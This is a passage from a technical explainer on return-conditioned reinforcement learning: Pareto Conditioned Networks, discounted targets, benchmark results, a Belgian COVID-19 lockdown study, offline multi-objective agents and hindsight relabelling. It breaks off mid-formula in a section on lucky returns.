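| Steps left | Return that followed | Action taken |
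|---|---|---|
| 2 | (11, 0) | a |
| 2 | (10, 10) | a |
| 2 | (0, 11) | b |
| 2 | (1, 1) | b |
| 1 | (1, 0) | c |
| 1 | (0, 10) | d |

Each row at step two comes from two episodes, one that began with a and one that began with b. In a larger task, most combinations of state, return and horizon occur once or never, so a neural network replaces the table and generalises to combinations with little or no data.

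Training such a network was harder than the table suggests. Srivastava and colleagues first added the target to the state as extra inputs and got very inconsistent results. They explain that a network can easily learn to ignore the target and still predict most actions fairly well, especially early on, when the recorded episodes are much alike. Multiplying the signals from the target with those from the state made the target harder to ignore and the results more reliable. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) found the same in concurrent work, *Reward-Conditioned Policies*.

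Kumar and colleagues did not subtract the reward already received from the target. Their agent draws a target at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end, although the training examples carry the reward that was still to come at each step. Srivastava and colleagues point out this mismatch. In the two-step task, an agent with a fixed target of (10, 10) would still have (10, 10) as its input at step two, where the examples contain only (1, 0) and (0, 10). Neither matches the input, so nothing in the data favours d. The return-conditioned agents of Kumar and colleagues did clearly worse on all four benchmark tasks than a variant conditioned on the estimated advantage of an action over the policy's average. Kumar and colleagues did not test a target that shrinks as reward arrives, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from keeping it fixed.

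Srivastava and colleagues also tested whether a trained agent responds to its target by giving one agent a range of targets in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and averaging its returns over 100 episodes per target. The correlation between desired and obtained returns was about 0.98, which shows that higher targets bring higher returns but not that the returns match the targets. Some agents also failed to produce very low returns when asked, which is unsurprising because the algorithm keeps only the best episodes for training.

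### The algorithm, step by step

In *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, Mathieu Reymond, Eugenio Bargiacchi and Ann Nowé use the idea to learn a whole Pareto front with one network. Its inputs are the state, the remaining target and the horizon, which is the number of steps the agent should still take. Its output is a score for each action. Training goes as follows:

1. The agent plays a few episodes with random actions, and the algorithm stores them.
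2. The algorithm splits every stored episode into steps and labels each step with the return vector and the number of steps that followed it.
3. It trains the network to predict the recorded action from the state and these labels.
4. It picks a non-dominated return from the stored episodes, raises one objective a little, and uses the result as the target for a new episode.
5. The agent plays the episode. After each step it subtracts the reward from the target and one from the horizon, which never drops below one.
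6. The algorithm stores the new episode, deletes the least useful ones if the store is full, and after a set number of episodes goes back to step 2.

The training loss in step 3 is cross-entropy, the usual loss for sorting examples into classes, with the actions as classes:

$$H = -\sum_{a} y_a \log \pi(a \mid s_t, \mathbf{g}_t, h_t)$$

Here $y_a$ is 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for the others. If the network gives that action a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and at 0.9 it is 0.11. The formula resembles the policy-gradient loss from the earlier section, except that no reward multiplies the logarithm, because the reward is now an input to the network.

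This makes training steadier than in Q-learning, where the value the network is trained to predict changes whenever its own estimates change. Here, an episode that earned (10, 10) stays a correct example of how to earn (10, 10), however much the network changes.

The network has one branch for the state and one for the target and horizon. Each branch outputs 64 numbers between 0 and 1. The network multiplies each number from one branch by the matching number from the other, and a small network turns the 64 products into action scores.

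#### Asking for slightly more

A network trained on random episodes can reproduce only the returns of random episodes, so the algorithm has to set higher targets. For each target, it starts from a non-dominated return picked at random, so that every part of the front has the same chance of improvement. It then picks one objective $o$ and adds a random amount between zero and $\sigma_o$, the standard deviation of that objective among the non-dominated returns. Reymond and colleagues change only one objective at a time to keep the input close to the training data.

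Suppose the agent in the two-step task has tried every plan except a followed by d. Its non-dominated returns are (11, 0) and (0, 11), and the standard deviation of each objective is 5.5. The algorithm might raise (0, 11) to (5, 11). The most similar example is (0, 11), which goes with b, so the network probably gives b the higher score. But during training the agent samples actions using probabilities computed from the scores, so it sometimes takes a. The remaining target is then (−5, 11). The closest example for step two is (0, 10), which goes with d, so the agent probably takes d and ends with (10, 10), a new point on the front.

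As the paper describes this step, the horizon stays the same when the target goes up, so the two can contradict each other. In Deep Sea Treasure, where every move lowers the time score by one, the algorithm could set a target time score of −7 with a horizon of ten moves, which would give a score of −10.

After training, the agent stops picking at random and always takes the action with the highest score.

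#### Deciding which episodes to keep

With a single objective, an algorithm can simply keep the episodes with the highest returns. Vectors have no such order. If the algorithm kept only the non-dominated episodes, it might have just a handful of them, and Reymond and colleagues warn that it would then keep collecting similar episodes. Their solution is to score each stored episode:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} -d & \text{if the crowding distance is above } 0.2 \\ -2(d + \kappa) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

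Here $d$ is the distance from the episode's return to the nearest non-dominated return in the store, and $\kappa$ is a small constant. To compute a return's crowding distance, the algorithm sorts the returns by each objective in turn, measures the gap between that return's two neighbours, and adds up the gaps. It deletes the episodes with the lowest scores.

A non-dominated return scores 0 if it is isolated and $-2\kappa$ if it is in a crowded spot, so the algorithm deletes duplicates before unusual episodes. In the two-step task, it deletes the episode with return (1, 1) first, because that return is about 10 away from the nearest non-dominated one. The published pseudocode for the crowding distance does not rescale the objectives, so the effect of the 0.2 threshold depends on the units of the rewards.

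### Subtracting discounted rewards

Without discounting, the agent subtracts each reward as it is. With discounting, the subtraction has to match the labels. Reymond and colleagues define the label of step $t$ as

$$\sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{i}\,\mathbf{r}_i$$

which discounts every reward to the start of the episode, as the accrued reward does. The agent must therefore subtract the reward in its discounted form:

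$$\mathbf{g}_{t+1} = \mathbf{g}_t - \gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{r}_t$$

The paper shows the subtraction only for step 0, where the factor $\gamma^0 = 1$ makes no difference. *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022), a later application of the method, omits the factor at every step, which is correct only if $\gamma = 1$.

Another option is to discount the labels to the current step. The remaining target then needs rescaling after each reward:

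$$\tilde{\mathbf{g}}_{t+1} = \frac{\tilde{\mathbf{g}}_t - \mathbf{r}_t}{\gamma}$$

In the two-step task with $\gamma = 0.5$, taking a and then d returns (10, 5), because the second reward counts half. If the agent discounts to the start, the remaining target after a is (0, 5), and so is the label for d. If it discounts to the current step, both are $(0, 5)/0.5 = (0, 10)$. Either convention works as long as training and execution use the same one. If the agent gives the target (0, 5) to a network trained with the label (0, 10), the input doesn't match that label.

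Discounting to the current step suits episodes of varying length better. If returns are discounted to the start of the episode and $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward of 8 on the next step has the label 8 at the start and 2 two steps later, even if the situation is otherwise the same. The network cannot correct for this unless all episodes last equally long, because its input includes the remaining horizon but not the number of steps already taken. However, rescaling the target at each step magnifies a shortfall. With $\gamma = 0.99$, missing the target by 1 at the first step becomes a gap of 2.7 after 100 steps. This growth is correct, since later rewards count for less, but it can move the remaining target far from any value in the training data.

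*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a "stock" to the state, which is the accrued reward divided by $\gamma^t$, with a starting value that the designer can choose. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) updates the stock by adding the reward and then dividing by $\gamma$. If the stock starts at minus the target, it equals minus the remaining target at every later step, so the identity from the start of this section also holds with discounting.

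Schmidhuber would avoid the problem by not discounting. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite over an infinite horizon, but an agent with an explicit horizon can add up undiscounted rewards.

### Results on four benchmarks

Reymond and colleagues compared their method with two others that learn sets of policies. Multi-Objective Natural Evolution Strategies (MONES) learns a probability distribution over network parameters. Each draw from it should give a different good policy, but a policy's return is unknown until the policy is run. The Radial Algorithm trains a fixed number of separate policies, each with a different weighting of the objectives' gradients.

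The table gives the hypervolume and ε-indicator, averaged over five runs. The ε-indicator is the largest gap between any point on the true front and the closest return that the algorithm achieved, so lower is better.

| Task | Measure | Pareto Conditioned Networks | MONES | Radial Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Hypervolume | 22,845 | 17,385 | 22,437 |
| Deep Sea Treasure | ε-indicator | 0.039 | 0.687 | 0.667 |
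| Minecart | Hypervolume | 197.6 | 123.8 | 123.9 |
| Minecart | ε-indicator | 0.271 | 1.596 | 1.000 |
| Crossroad | Hypervolume | 539.5 | 429.1 | 466.0 |
| Crossroad | ε-indicator | 0.247 | 0.660 | 0.408 |

In Deep Sea Treasure, the best run recovered all ten points of the concave front. At least one run did not, since the average ε-indicator was not 0. It may have been only one, because four runs with a hypervolume of 22,855 and one with 22,807 would give exactly the published mean and standard deviation. MONES results varied far more, with a standard deviation of 6,521.

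The Radial Algorithm found only the two ends of the front. A weighted sum of the objectives' gradients is the gradient of their weighted sum, so the algorithm misses the hollows in the front, as described in the first section. Its hypervolume was still 98 percent of the value for Pareto Conditioned Networks. Shah and Jeewa's experiment showed the same weakness of hypervolume on this task. The ε-indicator separates the two methods much better.

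The three objectives in Minecart are the amounts of two kinds of ore and the fuel used. The cart holds 1.5 units of ore, so most of the policies the new method found collect amounts on the line where the two ores add up to 1.5. A few fill the cart only partly and save some fuel. The other two methods found only a few of the possible mixtures and always used more fuel.

Crossroad is a traffic task that the researchers built. The agent sees the scene as an image and controls the lights where a two-lane road crosses a single-lane one. Its two objectives are the number of cars that get through and the time that cars wait. The policies from Pareto Conditioned Networks dominated all the others except the one that never switches the lights, which all three methods found.

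Both measures score the set of returns an algorithm achieves. They do not show whether each target led to its own return. A network that achieved (11, 0) when asked for (10, 10), and (10, 10) when asked for (11, 0), would get the same scores as a perfect one.

#### Up to nine objectives

To test with more objectives, Reymond and colleagues designed Walkroom, a grid with one dimension per objective. Each move lowers the return by one on the objective for the dimension in which the agent moves. The episode ends when the agent reaches an uneven border, where each goal is a different trade-off. They generated random versions with two to nine objectives and ran each algorithm 20 times on each version.

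With up to four objectives, MONES matched or beat Pareto Conditioned Networks on the ε-indicator. Reymond and colleagues attribute this to a few points that their networks missed, which affect the ε-indicator heavily because it measures only the largest gap. Their networks were generally better on hypervolume and on a version of the ε-indicator that averages the gaps. With five or more objectives, MONES fell clearly behind. The Radial Algorithm did poorly throughout, and they could not run it beyond five objectives because the number of policies it needs grows exponentially.

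Pareto Conditioned Networks scales well partly because each extra objective adds one number to the network's input, whereas the output of MO-CDQN grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

Walkroom is also an unusually easy task for this kind of policy. A target of (−3, −5) means three moves in one dimension and five in the other, so the remaining target is practically a list of the moves still to make. An agent can reach any goal on the front by always moving towards the border in some dimension where the remaining target is below zero. In Minecart, the agent can't work out where to drive just from the ore it still has to collect. The Walkroom results show that the method can handle targets with many numbers, but they are weaker evidence that it can handle tasks with many objectives and complicated routes.

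### When the agent is certain to reach its target

In a deterministic task, an agent that exactly follows a table of past actions always reaches a target return recorded in that table. Suppose the table contains complete episodes, one of which began in the agent's starting state and earned $\mathbf{g}_0$ in $h$ steps without discounting. Given $\mathbf{g}_0$ as its target and $h$ as its horizon, the agent earns exactly $\mathbf{g}_0$ in $h$ steps if it always takes an action that the table lists for its current state, remaining target and remaining horizon.

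The starting combination $(s, \mathbf{g}, h)$ is in the store by assumption. The agent takes an action that some stored episode took at this combination. The task is deterministic, so the agent receives the same reward $\mathbf{r}$ and reaches the same next state $s'$ as in that episode. The episode's next step is labeled $(s', \mathbf{g} - \mathbf{r}, h - 1)$, which is also the agent's new combination, so that combination is in the store too. The argument repeats until the episode ends, when the remaining target is zero and the agent has earned exactly $\mathbf{g}_0$.

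The agent may follow examples from different stored episodes as it pursues one return. In the two-step task, it can take its first step towards (0, 11) using the example from the episode of b followed by d, then take its second using the example of d from an episode that began with a.

Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, prove a similar result for the whole learning process, in which the agent repeatedly collects episodes and learns from them. They assume finite tasks with deterministic transitions, unlimited data, and a starting policy that gives every action some probability. Under these conditions, from the first round of training onwards, the agent fulfils every command it can encounter and reach with certainty. To cover returns, they add the accumulated reward to the state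 and define the goal as the final accumulated reward. Goals can be vectors of whole numbers, so the result applies to several objectives.

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) bounds how far the achieved return can fall short of the target in tasks that are almost deterministic. Its proof requires that the data cover the target and that the target be reduced by exactly the reward received, a step that Kumar and colleagues left out. Random outcomes can invalidate the proof, as a later section explains.

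Pareto Conditioned Networks has no such guarantee even in a deterministic task, because the network only approximates the table and may pick an action that appears in no stored episode. The proof also doesn't establish whether a target is good. If the agent has never tried a followed by d, it can reach (0, 11) and (11, 0) perfectly without having (10, 10) on its list.

In a deterministic task, designers can easily check which returns the agent reaches. The trained agent doesn't choose actions at random, so the same target from the same starting state always gives the same return. Designers can therefore run the agent once on each non-dominated target in the store and offer the user only the returns it achieved.

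### Targets nobody has reached

If no stored episode matches a target, the ratio of counts is zero divided by zero. Štrupl and colleagues at first leave the policy undefined in this case, and later give all actions equal probability for convenience. A neural network still outputs scores, so the agent's behaviour depends on how the network generalises. Kumar and colleagues hope it will generalise to higher returns than any in its training data, but say this may or may not work.

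The agent can do badly even when the target is lower than what it could achieve. Suppose a user who doesn't know the front sets the target (4, 5) in the two-step task, and the network copies the most similar example it has. At step one, the closest example is (1, 1), which is paired with action b. If the algorithm has already deleted that episode, the closest is (0, 11), which is also paired with b. The remaining target is then (4, 4), which is closer to (1, 0) than to (0, 10), so the agent takes c and ends with (1, 1). This is the only dominated total in the task, and the agent could have reached (10, 10), which exceeds the target in both objectives. A real network does not copy the nearest example so literally, but nothing in its training prevents this outcome.

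The mistake arises because training treats a target as a number to match rather than a minimum. It is the same failure as in the first section, b followed by c, and it recurs whenever the target is not a total the agent can reach.

Srivastava and colleagues ran into a related problem in Lunar Lander. Subtracting a negative reward raises the remaining target, sometimes above any return the agent can still achieve, so during evaluation they capped the target at an estimate of the highest possible return. With several objectives, capping each one separately is not enough. In the two-step task, neither total can exceed 11, so a target of (11, 11) respects both caps, but no plan reaches it.

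How an agent responds to targets beyond its training data also depends on the type of model. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) allows a random forest, a collection of decision trees, in place of the neural network. Decision trees compare inputs with thresholds learned from the data, so raising a target that is already above the highest threshold changes nothing. The agent acts as it would for a target at the edge of its experience. A neural network has no such limit, and its scores can keep changing in ways that the data do not support.

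Schmidhuber proposed commands of the form "more than this much reward". To train the network on them, the algorithm labels a past episode with half, three quarters or seven eighths of its return, plus a marker that means "more than". The episode with return (10, 10) then also serves as an example for "more than (5, 5)". When a user asks for more than (4, 5), this example is a close match and starts with action a, so an agent that copies the nearest example ends with (10, 10).

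Taking a fraction of the label works only for positive rewards. In Deep Sea Treasure, an episode of eight moves has a time score of −8. Half of that is −4, which the episode did not reach, so the label would be false. For negative rewards, the algorithm would have to subtract some amount from the label instead.

Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, tested commands that specify a relation between a number and the return. Their agents learned to follow these commands in a simple tabular problem and in CartPole, where a neural network balances a pole on a moving cart. Both tests used scalar returns, so it remains open how well the approach works for return vectors.

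## How well does conditioning on targets work beyond small test problems?

Reymond et al. (2022) used Pareto Conditioned Networks to study how Belgium could have eased its first COVID-19 lockdown. This task is harder than the algorithm's original benchmarks because the actions are continuous and the epidemic's course is partly random. In other large applications, researchers have moved from conditioning on a particular return to conditioning on a trade-off between objectives.

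### Easing a lockdown

*Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* trains an agent in a simulated epidemic. The epidemic model had already been fitted to Belgian hospital data and antibody surveys. It divides the population into ten age groups, and each group into people who are susceptible, exposed, infected, in hospital, in intensive care, recovered or dead. The disease spreads according to how often the age groups meet at home, at work, at school and elsewhere.

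Each week, the agent chooses three numbers between 0 and 1, which set the share of normal contacts allowed at work and on transport, at school, and in leisure time. The simulation starts on 1 March 2020 and imposes the real lockdown on 14 March. The agent takes over on 4 May and makes about 17 weekly decisions before the simulation ends on 31 August. Schools stay closed in July and August whatever the agent chooses.

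The first of the two objectives is minus the number of new hospital admissions, or minus the number of infections in a second set of experiments. The second is minus the number of contacts that people lose, which stands in for the social burden.

The modified network replaces the original's action scores with three outputs, one for each number the agent has to choose. It learns to match the recorded actions by reducing the squared error, and the agent explores by adding random noise to its outputs. Training also adds a little noise to the recorded returns, so that the network relies less on exact totals that a random epidemic might not reproduce.

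The agents trained on a deterministic version of the epidemic and on a random one, and were compared with 100 fixed policies, each keeping one level of restrictions throughout. The table shows the results for hospital admissions, based on normalised returns and averaged over five runs.

| Policies | Hypervolume | Average gap to the best known front | Average gap between target and result | Largest gap between target and result |
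|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the deterministic epidemic | 0.679 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.046 |
| Trained on the random epidemic | 0.674 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.068 |
| Fixed | 0.600 | 0.058 | – | – |

Some of the learned policies led to over 20,000 fewer hospital admissions than a fixed policy with the same social burden. The learned policies also came close to their targets. The average gap of 0.024 in the random epidemic corresponds to 3,633 more admissions than the user asked for, and the gap of 0.007 in the deterministic one to 1,059. (The paper lists the two admission figures in the opposite order, but only this pairing fits the ratio between the gaps.)

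These results don't show how closely a single outbreak would follow its target, because the researchers averaged the returns over repeated simulations before comparing them with the target. They also note that the random epidemic is an easy test, since the states that can follow a given action are similar. In a country of over 11 million people, much of the randomness at the individual level averages out. The researchers did not compare the method with any other learning algorithm.

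Some policies met their targets but lifted restrictions before the epidemic had died out, which no health official would want. Infections began to rise towards the end of August. Hospital admissions rise later than infections, and the simulation stopped before most of them occurred, so the total number of admissions stayed low. Other policies achieved similar returns without loosening early. A user who specifies only a return cannot choose between the two kinds of policy, so someone has to inspect what each policy does. If the simulation ran into the autumn, the total would include the admissions caused by loosening early.

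To use such a policy in a real epidemic, officials would also have to keep the remaining target up to date. Hospitals count admissions, but nobody counts lost contacts directly, so officials would have to estimate them from the model. Infections are easier to track in the simulator, because the state includes the number of susceptible people, and the total infections so far equal the fall in that number since the start.

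### A target return or a set of weights

Many later methods take preference weights as an input, either alongside a target return or instead of one. A target specifies the totals the episode should end with, while weights specify how much one objective matters relative to another. For example, a weight of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on energy means that one unit of speed is worth four units of energy.

To set a target, the user has to know roughly which totals are possible, since an agent may behave badly when it gets a target it can't reach. Choosing weights doesn't require this knowledge, because any set of weights has a best policy. But the user doesn't learn what totals the weights will produce until the agent has run, and the same weights may give very different totals in another task.

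Weights can also give only coarse control. In the two-step task, a user can move the weight on objective one from 0.1 to 0.9 and still get (10, 10), but moving it from 0.9 to 0.92 changes the total to (11, 0). With a target, the user can also ask for a point in a concave part of the front, such as the mining company's mixed site, that no choice of weights would produce.

An agent that maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights doesn't need its accrued reward, because the reward so far adds the same amount to the final score whatever the agent does next. If a reward is lower than expected, this agent carries on as before, while an agent with a target has more reward left to collect and may change course. The agent with fixed weights can therefore run without a reward signal after training, which is a large practical advantage on a robot, but only if the user's preferences are linear.

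### Learning from recorded episodes

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes, without trying actions itself. Return-conditioned policies suit this setting because they learn by copying recorded actions. *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (Zhu, Dang and Grover, 2023) introduces D4MORL, a benchmark with several objectives, and a family of agents called Pareto-Efficient Decision Agents.

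D4MORL contains 1.8 million episodes of up to 500 steps from six simulated robot tasks. Five tasks have two objectives, such as speed and saving energy, and one has three. Zhu and colleagues generated the episodes using sets of policies that an earlier algorithm, PGMORL, had trained for different weightings of the objectives. They drew weightings at random and ran the policy that best matched them. They left the policy's actions unchanged in the expert data but disturbed them 65 percent of the time in the amateur data. In most tasks, they did this by multiplying the actions by a random factor between 0.35 and 1.65.

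The agents take the state, the weights and the return still to come as inputs. One version uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to process the last 20 steps, and a simpler version uses only the current step. The transformer tended to ignore the weights when they were a separate input, a problem similar to the one Srivastava and colleagues had with targets. Joining the weights to every other input solved it.

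The user supplies only the weights. A linear regression fitted to the expert data predicts the return vector that goes with them, which the agent uses as its target. Zhu and colleagues added this step because no policy can reach the highest recorded return on every objective at once.

A straight line can fit a front badly, as the two-step task shows. Suppose the data contain the best episodes for weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 on objective one, with returns (0, 11), (10, 10) and (11, 0). The regression then predicts (7, 7) for equal weights, which is less than the agent can get, and (12.5, 1.5) for all the weight on objective one, which the agent cannot achieve. An agent that copies the closest example would still take a and d for equal weights, so the error may be harmless. Zhu and colleagues suggest trying other kinds of regression, especially when preferences are not linear.

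The table compares the hypervolume of the simpler agent with that of the policies that produced the data. The units differ between tasks.

| Task | Expert data: recorded policies | Expert data: agent | Amateur data: recorded policies | Amateur data: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6.32 | 6.41 | 5.61 | 6.07 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.79 | 5.78 | 5.68 | 5.77 |
| Hopper | 2.09 | 2.02 | 1.97 | 1.76 |
| Hopper, three objectives | 3.73 | 3.42 | 3.09 | 2.77 |
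| Swimmer | 3.25 | 3.24 | 2.11 | 2.79 |
| Walker2d | 5.21 | 5.14 | 4.99 | 4.98 |

On expert data, the agent nearly matched the recorded policies in most tasks. On amateur data, it outperformed them in three tasks but fell about a tenth short in both versions of Hopper. The regression that set the targets used expert data in every case, which gave the amateur results some help. Zhu and colleagues say that fitting it to the best amateur episodes gives similar results.

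The experiments give less evidence about how well agents follow a target return. Zhu and colleagues found that the returns followed the targets closely, but they combined the objectives into one weighted number before comparing returns with targets. An agent could match this number while getting too much of one objective and too little of the other.

A test on HalfCheetah suggests that weights and vector targets carry much of the same information. When the simpler agent received the weights as an input, it reached a hypervolume of 5.78 with either a vector target or a weighted-sum target. Without the weights, it reached 4.19 with a vector and 2.89 with a weighted sum. When the agent is given the weights, the target return mainly helps it distinguish good recorded episodes from bad ones. The benchmark can't show whether vector targets reach the concave parts of a Pareto front, because the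 recorded policies were trained for weighted sums and probably have few returns there.

Later methods have outperformed these agents. *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the highest hypervolume throughout the amateur data, with the largest gains on Ant, Swimmer and Hopper. In *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a flow policy, which turns random noise step by step into a short sequence of states and actions. They trained it first on all the selected data, then only on episodes from the best two fronts in the data.

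They tested it on versions of D4MORL with 30 percent of the data removed, so some preferences were missing from training. With expert data and a narrowed range of preferences, it reached a hypervolume of 3.81 on the three-objective Hopper task, compared with 3.32 for the simpler agent from 2023 and 3.15 for MODULI, a diffusion-based method from 2024. Most gains were much smaller, with a median of about 1 percent in hypervolume across 36 comparisons, but the points were spread much more evenly along the front.

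The flow policy also takes a return vector as input, but Yang and colleagues always set it to its maximum when running the policy, after a normalisation that accounts for the weights, so the user controls the policy only through the weights. Removing the numerical weights lowered the hypervolume on all six tasks, including from 3.70 to 3.21 on three-objective Hopper. The return input is used only to get the best behaviour the policy has learned for the given weights, and no longer as a target that counts down.

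The policy also accepts short written preferences, such as a request to run economically. Removing them made little difference except on three-objective Hopper. The preferences came from fixed templates, so the experiments don't show that users can phrase requests freely.

Rewards-in-Context, a method from 2024, applies reward conditioning to language models. It adds the scores that each reply received, for instance for helpfulness and harmlessness, to the model's input and trains the model to reproduce the reply. The user can then ask for high scores on some qualities and lower scores on others. The scores apply to the finished reply, so the accrued reward is zero while the model writes and the target stays the same. Like other return-conditioned policies, the model learns from examples labelled with their outcomes, but it doesn't have to keep to a plan as rewards arrive.

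### Fair outcomes for many groups

Targets become harder to choose as the number of objectives grows, because the Pareto front may contain a huge number of points. If each objective is the benefit to one group of people, many of these points also distribute benefits very unequally. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2024) introduces Lorenz Conditioned Networks, which adapt Pareto Conditioned Networks to learn only the fairer part of the front.

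The method compares return vectors using a rule from research on income inequality. It sorts the values in a vector from smallest to largest and replaces each one with the sum of the values up to that point. For example, (8, 0) becomes (0, 8), and (5, 3) becomes (3, 8). One return Lorenz-dominates another if its new vector Pareto-dominates the other's, so (5, 3) Lorenz-dominates (8, 0), although neither original vector Pareto-dominates the other. Moving benefit from a better-off group to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, always gives a vector that Lorenz-dominates the original.

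In the two-step task, this rule keeps only (10, 10), because its new vector, (10, 20), beats the (0, 11) that both extremes have. The rule doesn't always pick the equal outcome. In the mining company's case, the mixed site's new vector is (4, 8) and the other two sites have (0, 11). All three stay on the list because the mixed site's total is lower.

A setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controls how strict the rule is. With $\sigma(\mathbf{v})$ for the sorted vector and $L(\mathbf{v})$ for the vector of running sums, the method compares

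$$\lambda\,\sigma(\mathbf{v}) + (1-\lambda)\,L(\mathbf{v})$$

At $\lambda = 0$, this is the Lorenz rule. Raising $\lambda$ never removes an option and may bring some back. For example, the returns (5, 4) and (8, 0) give $(4,\, 9 - 4\lambda)$ and $(0, 8)$, so the rule rejects (8, 0) if $\lambda$ is at most 0.25 and keeps it otherwise. Even at $\lambda = 1$, the rule can reject options that Pareto dominance keeps, because it treats the objectives as interchangeable, so (4, 2) beats (1, 3).

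Michailidis and colleagues tested the method on planning transport networks for Xi'an and Amsterdam, and report that it outperformed common alternatives, particularly with many objectives. They attribute this partly to the smaller set of returns the method has to learn.

The rule makes sense only if the objectives share a unit. For example, it is reasonable to add one district's benefit to another's, but not ore to fuel. The rule also compares expected returns, so when outcomes depend partly on chance, it may treat a policy as fair even if every episode is unequal.

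### Where Pareto Conditioned Networks lost

Michailidis and colleagues list water management, cyber defence and battery control among the other uses of Pareto Conditioned Networks. In his master's thesis, *Pareto Conditioned Networks in Continuous Action Spaces* (2024), Slavinskas adapted the algorithm to continuous actions and compared it with two algorithms that take weights, PGMORL and CAPQL. PGMORL trains a set of policies, while CAPQL trains one policy with the weights as an input. He ran more than 1,600 experiments and removed the random starting conditions from the tasks.

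| Task | Best result | Pareto Conditioned Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure, convex front | Pareto Conditioned Networks | Won, but took more steps than PGMORL and was less stable |
| Lunar Lander, four objectives | CAPQL | Learned to land after changes to exploration, but was less stable |
| Mountain Car | PGMORL | Never reached the top of the hill |

In Lunar Lander, the algorithm at first learned to save fuel and avoid crashes but not to land on the pad, even after ten million steps. Reducing the exploration noise over time and limiting the range of the network's outputs solved this. Slavinskas could not test PGMORL on this task because the version he used supports only two objectives.

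In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up momentum to get out of a valley, Pareto Conditioned Networks failed with 64 settings and up to ten million steps. Its front contained a single policy, in which the car stands still and saves fuel. CAPQL failed in the same way. PGMORL found policies that get the car to the top, though it needed many steps.

The training method helps explain this failure. Each move takes one unit of time, so every episode that fails to reach the top has the same time score. The algorithm can target a better score, but it has no stored example that achieves one, and a few random pushes won't take the car up the hill. Slavinskas concludes that the method works best when rewards come often.

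The thesis's rankings are not final, because they come from one person's tuning of one adaptation. One of its two measures, expected utility, is the average weighted sum over many sets of weights, which favours algorithms that maximise weighted sums directly. None of the three tasks tests the main advantage of the target-based method, since the only front whose shape Slavinskas describes is convex.

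### Does relabelling past episodes narrow what an agent learns?

Return-conditioned policies learn from past episodes labelled with the returns they achieved. Some researchers have tried a similar method with weights, replacing the weights the agent was given with the trade-off it achieved once the episode ends. For example, if the agent collects three units of objective one and one unit of objective two, the new weights are (0.75, 0.25).

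*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) tested hindsight relabelling with four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks. Relabelling harmed learning in 19 of the 36 combinations, by up to four standard deviations, improved it in one and made no clear difference in 16.

They trace the harm to the range of weights the agent trains on. If a hopping robot falls over early, the trade-off it achieved is a poor guide to the one it was asked to make. If many episodes end this way, the agent trains only on the narrow set of weights that these falls produce. In the harmed combinations, the agent's utility was more than 10 percent below the normal agent's for an average of 69 percent of possible weights. The errors in its value estimates were usually smaller than before, because it had become very good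 at the few weights it trained on.

In one task, relabelling half of the data did no harm, but relabelling all of it caused a collapse. Bonin and colleagues therefore mixed the requested weights and the achieved trade-off in a three-to-one ratio. This brought 16 of the 19 harmed combinations back to normal and cut the share of neglected weights from 69 to 6 percent.

Relabelling with weights can also help if the new weights don't depend on what the agent achieved. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) trained agents on a fixed reward function and on variations of it. They made the variations by multiplying the reward's coefficients by random factors between 0.25 and 4, and recomputed the rewards for past steps. Despite the paper's title, the agent's extra input describes the reward function, not a desired return. Performance on the original reward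 function rose by about 10 percent across 23 control tasks. Because this measures performance on only one objective, it doesn't show how well the agents cover a range of preferences.

The harm that Bonin and colleagues found doesn't necessarily apply to target returns, which they did not test. In a deterministic task, an episode that earned (1, 1) is a valid example of how to earn (1, 1). If the same episode is labeled with weights instead, its label becomes (0.5, 0.5), but its plan, b followed by c, is the worst of the four under equal weights. The agents in their experiments recompute the reward for the new weights, so they can still learn that the plan is bad, but they get less practice with other weights.

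Bonin and colleagues advise suspicion of any scheme that replaces a requested outcome with an achieved one, but for returns this advice goes further than their evidence. Pareto Conditioned Networks also can't mix in the requested return as a remedy, because an episode that was asked for (10, 10) and earned (1, 1) doesn't show how to earn (10, 10).

A return-conditioned agent can still end up with a narrow range of experience. In Mountain Car, the car stayed still because exploration never produced a success to copy. Keeping unusual episodes and raising the targets are meant to keep experience varied, but neither helps if the agent never reaches a better return. When chance affects the result, the return label can be misleading, because an episode may have reached its return by luck.

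## What happens when a target return was reached by luck?

A return-conditioned policy copies the actions in recorded episodes. If chance affects the rewards, some episodes reached their return by luck, and the same actions will usually bring a different return next time.

### Why the agent copies lucky actions

Srivastava and colleagues write the learned policy as a ratio of counts. If we leave out the horizon and divide both counts by the number of visits to state $s$, the ratio becomes

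$$\pi(a \mid s, \mathbf{R}) = \frac{\beta(a \mid s)\,P(\mathbf{R} \mid s, a)}{P(\mathbf{R} \mid s)}$$

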